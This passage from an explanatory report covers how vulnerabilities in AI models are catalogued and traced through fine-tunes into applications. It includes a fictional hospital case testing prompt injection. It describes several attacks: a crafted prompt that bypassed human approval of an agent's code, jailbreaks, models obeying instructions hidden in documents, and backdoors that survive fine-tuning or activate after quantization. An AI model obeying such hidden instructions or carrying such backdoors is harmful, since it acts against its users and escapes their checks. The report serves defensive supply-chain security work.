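| Behavioural weakness | Often remains, at a different rate | Usually remains, perhaps at a different rate | Remains |
| Serving software | Unrelated | Unrelated | Unrelated |

### What the databases contain

The CVE list held about 327,000 records in spring 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), and has probably passed 400,000 since. To pick out the AI-related ones, Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of AI agents to classify the records from 2021 to 2025 as non-AI, AI supply chain or adversarial AI.

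A model's behaviour can lead to a CVE when a particular program lets that behaviour cause harm. For example, CVE-2026-78379, listed in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, affects Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. Before version 0.8.5, a crafted prompt could bypass the step in which a person approves code before an AI agent runs it. Like any other CVE, the record includes an affected product, a range of versions and a fix.

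In October 2025, the CVE programme's AI working group presented a draft guide clarifying when flaws in AI products should get a CVE. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group emphasised that most of the problems arise in applications of models, not in the models.

OpenAI can issue CVE identifiers for its own products. Its policy excludes hallucinations and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also generally won't reserve a CVE for a problem on its servers. A company that uses only OpenAI's hosted models may therefore never see a CVE for a flaw that OpenAI has confirmed and repaired.

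The NVD has the same gaps. When NIST changed its priorities in April 2026, it also moved the unanalysed records from before March into a "Not Scheduled" category. A CVE for a little-known model server may therefore lack the list of affected products that a scanner needs. Anyone can email NIST to ask for an analysis.

Insights DB is closer to what a model scanner needs because it lists individual models on Hugging Face. Protect AI, which created the database, had scanned 4.47 million model versions by April 2025 and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models (*4M Models Scanned*, 2025). The database is now part of Palo Alto Networks' security products. It classifies models as safe, unsafe or suspicious, and users can dispute a finding (Palo Alto Networks, *Reporting New Threats*). The security company JFrog keeps a similar database. Its *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes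 a second check to determine whether code that runs during loading is malicious.

These scanners mostly look for dangerous code or operations in model files, so a "safe" label is little evidence that the model resists jailbreaks or has no backdoor trained into its weights.

AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, covers behaviour as well as software. It distinguishes a report, which documents one occurrence, from a vulnerability, which is a recurring failure. A rebuild in 2026 added 277 reports. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* says AVID has paused adding vulnerabilities because the field hasn't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. The first 58 reports for 2026 in AVID's *Database* are existing CVEs for software such as Langflow. Dozens of later ones are automated test results for one model, Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905.

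The *Language Model Security Database*, run by the testing company Promptfoo, is a larger collection of behavioural findings, with 985 entries and 1,119 models in September 2026. One entry lists twelve affected models by names such as "Llama 3.1 8B", without commits. The entry's `cveId` field contains `cba592a9`, which isn't a CVE number, so software that relied on the field's name would search the CVE list for an identifier that doesn't exist there.

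Many vulnerability reports never reach a formal database. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) identified 312,868 security-related discussions about AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub, and fewer than 0.1% had a CVE number. Many of the discussions are probably duplicates or questions, so the count overstates the number of missing CVEs. But a buyer who searches only the CVE list will still miss many vulnerability reports.

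### The argument over CVEs for model behaviour

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should get a CVE: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users fix it. NVIDIA's answer to both is almost always no. People can jailbreak or extract data from any model if they can query it without restriction, so a CVE would only restate a general fact about machine learning.

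NVIDIA compares this with an attack on a database through a badly written website. The database runs the attacker's query as designed, and the fault lies in the website that passed the query on. A CVE is useful for the website because developers can repair it.

AVID's records partly support this argument. Between the software CVEs and the Kimi tests are 66 reports, mostly about jailbreaks, and 52 of them have "Multiple Model" in the title. Separate CVEs for every affected model would produce many near-duplicates when NIST already can't keep up. StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* objects similarly to a CISA proposal for a CVE-like system for AI models, arguing that CVEs already create too much noise and that AI systems don't behave the same way every time.

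NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for deliberately poisoned weights. Users can identify and remove the specific file that contains a backdoor, although NVIDIA thinks checks on where models come from would often handle the problem better.

The main argument for identifiers is that people need a common name for each problem. At a forum in July 2026, the vulnerability researcher Jerry Gamblin described CVE as a naming system, according to notes from the CVE Program (2026). Without a shared name, a buyer can't easily ask a vendor whether it has dealt with a weakness, or check whether two databases describe the same one.

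Some weaknesses also differ between models. For example, the House chairmen said that some Chinese models write less secure code. A company could avoid that weakness by choosing another model, so an identifier would help its users, which is the subject of NVIDIA's second question.

*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky et al., 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes 31 classes of AI vulnerability. Many can be only partly patched because they come from the training data, the architecture or the training objective, so they are a poor fit for a system that mainly tracks fixable bugs. The report still recommends clear criteria for cataloguing them, since a weakness that nobody can fully fix may persist for years.

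A separate identifier for model behaviour could meet both concerns by giving people a common name without suggesting that a patch exists. To be useful for tracing, each record would need the exact commit, a test that others can repeat, and the failure rate for that model and for a few unrelated ones. None of the databases described here seems to require all three.

### The spread of 16,977 flagged models

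The largest attempt to trace flagged models into software is *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026). It started with the 16,977 models in Insights DB in January 2026, which the database had flagged for code that can run when the model loads, backdoors in the architecture, or unsafe operations that run when someone uses the model.

The team searched GitHub for each model's exact name and recorded any software packages that the matching projects published. It used the `base_model` tag on Hugging Face to find the models' parents and fine-tunes. It also searched the code of Spaces, the applications that people host on Hugging Face. The results were:

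| Where the team looked | Flagged models found | How widely they had spread |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Projects that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Parents of other models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Hosted applications | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

Not all of these references matter. The most referenced model, with 976 references in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests.

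The most widely used model outside testing is `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, the paper's short name for a classifier that labels text as positive or negative. Users have downloaded it more than 655,000 times. Insights DB flags it because its pickle file could run code when loaded. It appears 594 times in 449 repositories, and in 82 Spaces. Five of the repositories publish container images that include it.

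Developers have also fine-tuned distilbert-student, a flagged model, into 24 other models. These account for more than half of the downloads of all 419 derived models (11,925 of 22,963). Only four of the 24 use Safetensors. The scanner had not checked most of the other 20, and several that it had checked triggered warnings. The problem may have spread from the original model, or the warnings may come from the fine-tuners' own use of pickle. Across all the families, 43 of the 419 derived models were themselves flagged.

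Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files, to see how developers load these models. Some files pass the model's name directly to a loading function. Others pass it through variables or the developer's own functions first, or load the model only under certain conditions. None of the recurring patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin.

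The team then looked for places where code loads a flagged model in a way that could trigger the model's flaw. It found 553, of which 533 involved code that can run when the model loads. In 272 of these, the function had no safeguard against this. In the other 261, the developer had switched off or not set an available safeguard.

However, a safeguard may be on even if the developer hasn't set it. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function has restricted what a file can run unless the developer chooses otherwise. The same line of Python can therefore be dangerous on one computer and fairly safe on another, depending on the installed version of PyTorch, which ordinary composition analysis can identify. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't run the programs, so some of the code may never load the model.

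For a buyer, the study's biggest limitation is that it matched only names and declared tags. If a developer had copied distilbert-student into a project as `sentiment-v2`, the search wouldn't have found it. It would also have missed names that a program assembles while running, private code, and fine-tunes without a `base_model` tag. The researchers consider their counts a likely lower bound on exposure. File hashes and weight comparisons could find many renamed copies.

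Nguyen and colleagues recommend machine-readable vulnerability records for models, so that tools could pass on warnings about fine-tunes and the applications that contain them. They also suggest warning developers when their code downloads a flagged model, since many will never visit its page on Hugging Face.

### Whether fine-tunes inherit weaknesses and backdoors

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that inheritance runs only from parent to child. If northlab introduced a flaw while training Heron-7B, triage-chat may have it too. Heron-7B and its other fine-tunes don't inherit flaws that clinicsoft introduced while training triage-chat.

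Fine-tuned models often inherit behavioural weaknesses from their base models, but not always. *One Leak Away* (2025) tested jailbreak prompts developed on several base models against five fine-tunes of each. Prompts developed on a fine-tune's own base model worked significantly better on it than prompts developed on unrelated models. This is good evidence that knowing the base model helps predict which applications have a weakness.

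*Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) found that images that defeat a base model's safeguards often don't work on fully fine-tuned versions of it. But the underlying weakness was still there, because the researchers, using only the base model, could find other images that did work. A buyer who repeats a published test and sees no failures therefore can't conclude that the weakness is gone, since other inputs may still exploit it.

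A fine-tuned model can also be more vulnerable than its base model. Several studies cited in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) found that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safeguards. The fine-tuner may not know this has happened. An application may therefore be vulnerable even if its base model has no known vulnerabilities.

The results for backdoors vary even more. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), further training on clean data reduced the persistence of a simple backdoor to 0% in one small model and below 5% in another. Backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning remained effective.

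*MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports an intermediate case, in which a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned for an unrelated task. The model was 91.55% accurate on that task, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so ordinary accuracy tests would be very unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

Quantization can also change the result. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) demonstrates backdoors that stay inactive in the original model and become active after quantization. The effect varied between quantization methods, even at the same number of bits. An audit of the full-precision model therefore can't show that a 4-bit copy is free of backdoors, so the buyer should test the file that the application runs.

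Knowing the base model can make backdoors easier to find. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites a 2026 detection method that works less well without the base model's weights. An investigator who has identified the base model could use its weights with this method.

### One application, four records

Software suppliers can use a standard format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) to state whether a known flaw affects their product. The four possible statuses are not affected, affected, fixed and under investigation. In 2026, the CVE programme began a trial that lets suppliers add these statuses to the CVE records of components they use, according to *CVE Announce* (2026).

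Tracing a flawed component to the products that contain it is hard even for ordinary software. At the July forum, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat blamed inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers. Olandt suggested putting package URLs into bills of materials, which would also help trace models that have package URLs.

Suppose a hospital uses WardNotes 2.1, a fictional desktop program that summarises doctors' letters. A researcher reports that the model Heron-7B often obeys instructions hidden in documents it summarises. It obeyed them in 124 of 200 test documents (62%), while a corrected version that northlab has just released obeyed them in 18 (9%). The hospital wants to know whether WardNotes has the same weakness.

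1. **Ask the vendor.** The bill of materials lists a model called `wardnotes-lm`, with no hash and no base model. A search for "Heron" finds nothing.
2. **Find the file.** The installer contains a 3.9 GB file called `assets.dat`, which starts with the letters "GGUF". Its header describes a 4-bit model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The hash isn't in the database, but the tokenizer is the same as Heron-7B's.
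3. **Compare the weights.** The investigator converts the weights back to ordinary numbers. Trace, the comparison of matrix sizes, shortlists Heron-7B and 40 of its fine-tunes. The investigator checks that Zhu and colleagues' second test can recognise quickquant's 4-bit copy of Heron-7B, then runs it on WardNotes. The result is below 10⁻²⁰, so WardNotes almost certainly belongs to the Heron family.
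4. **Find the closest relative.** After subtracting Heron-7B, the difference that remains has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with triage-chat's and about 0.02 with those of the other 39 fine-tunes. A value of 0.6 is what to expect if triage-chat's training moved the weights 3 units from the base and later changes moved them 4 units in an unrelated direction, since 3 / √(3² + 4²) = 0.6. WardNotes came out two months after triage-chat and probably descends from it, though both could come from a model that nobody released.
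5. **Search for known flaws.** The investigator looks up WardNotes, both likely ancestors and the software that runs the model. This finds three more records.
6. **Check each record against the application.** The results are in the table.

| Known flaw | What the investigator finds in WardNotes 2.1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| triage-chat's pickle file can run code on loading | WardNotes contains a GGUF file and no pickle file | Not affected |
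| Version 1.4 of the software that runs the model can crash on a malformed file | Version 2.0 of WardNotes had this software, and 2.1 has the repaired version, 1.5 | Fixed |
| Heron-7B obeys instructions hidden in documents | WardNotes obeyed them in 70 of 200 test documents | Affected |
| An attacker planted a backdoor in triage-chat's training data, with an unknown trigger | WardNotes probably descends from triage-chat, but nobody knows what to test | Under investigation |

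The "not affected" verdict covers only the hospital's computers. The vendor's developers may have opened triage-chat's pickle file while building WardNotes, so the hospital should ask whether those developers checked their own systems.

To test the weakness to hidden instructions, the investigator ran the 200 documents through WardNotes itself, because the vendor's prompt and filters could reduce the weakness or make it worse. The failure rate was 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 42%. Part of the weakness remained after the two rounds of training and the quantization. The match to Heron-7B was a good reason to run the test, but the investigator couldn't have predicted from it whether the rate would be 62%, 35% or close to zero.

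Even if WardNotes had followed none of the hidden instructions, the true rate at which it follows them in similar documents could still be as high as about 1.5%. Differently worded instructions might also work where the published ones fail. The hospital would need a wider test, or evidence that something in WardNotes blocks hidden instructions, before changing the verdict to "not affected".

The hospital could have run this test without identifying the model, which would have been quicker for one application and one weakness. Identification becomes worthwhile when a company has 200 applications and hundreds of possible tests, because it narrows down which tests to run on which applications. No test exists for the backdoor, and the only reason to suspect WardNotes is that its model probably descends from triage-chat.

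An investigator tracing vulnerabilities can also accept weaker evidence of a match than one settling a dispute over copying. Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA on the principle that a false accusation is worse than failing to detect a related model. For a buyer looking for a flaw, a missed match is worse because it can leave a vulnerable application in use, whereas a false match leads to some unnecessary testing and an email to the vendor.

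The hospital should next send its results to the vendor and ask for a version without the weakness. Making one is harder than updating a library, because the vendor can't put northlab's corrected weights into WardNotes and keep its own training. Someone has to repeat triage-chat's training on the corrected base, or skip that training, and the vendor then has to repeat its own training and the quantization. Each of these steps could weaken the model's safeguards again, so the hospital should repeat the 200 tests on the new version.

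In the meantime, the hospital has to decide whether to keep using the feature, switch it off or reduce the risk. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a similar choice between deploying, blocking and patching for organisations that reuse fine-tunes, and offers a safety patch that needs no further training. The hospital probably can't install that patch in the model, though, because it bought WardNotes as a finished program. It can still stop WardNotes from sending messages or changing patient records on the basis of a summary, and require staff to check the original letter before acting. RAND's researchers recommend this kind of safeguard for weaknesses that nobody can fully patch.

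For the suspected backdoor, the hospital can ask the vendor whether the application's model started from triage-chat. If the vendor shows that it didn't, and that the two models share only an ancestor without the tampered data, the verdict becomes "not affected". If the vendor confirms the link, the hospital still won't know whether the backdoor survived. It could reasonably switch the feature off until clinicsoft releases a clean model or someone finds the trigger.

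If WardNotes ran on the vendor's server instead, the hospital could still test the 200 documents, but it couldn't inspect the model file or the software. A behavioural test such as Stemma might link the model to Heron-7B, but with a higher risk of a false alarm. The records about the pickle file and the serving software would remain under investigation until the vendor answered.

For the installed version, the hospital can record each verdict with the date and the hash of `assets.dat`. If the file in WardNotes 2.2 has a different hash, the investigator has to compare the weights and run the tests again.
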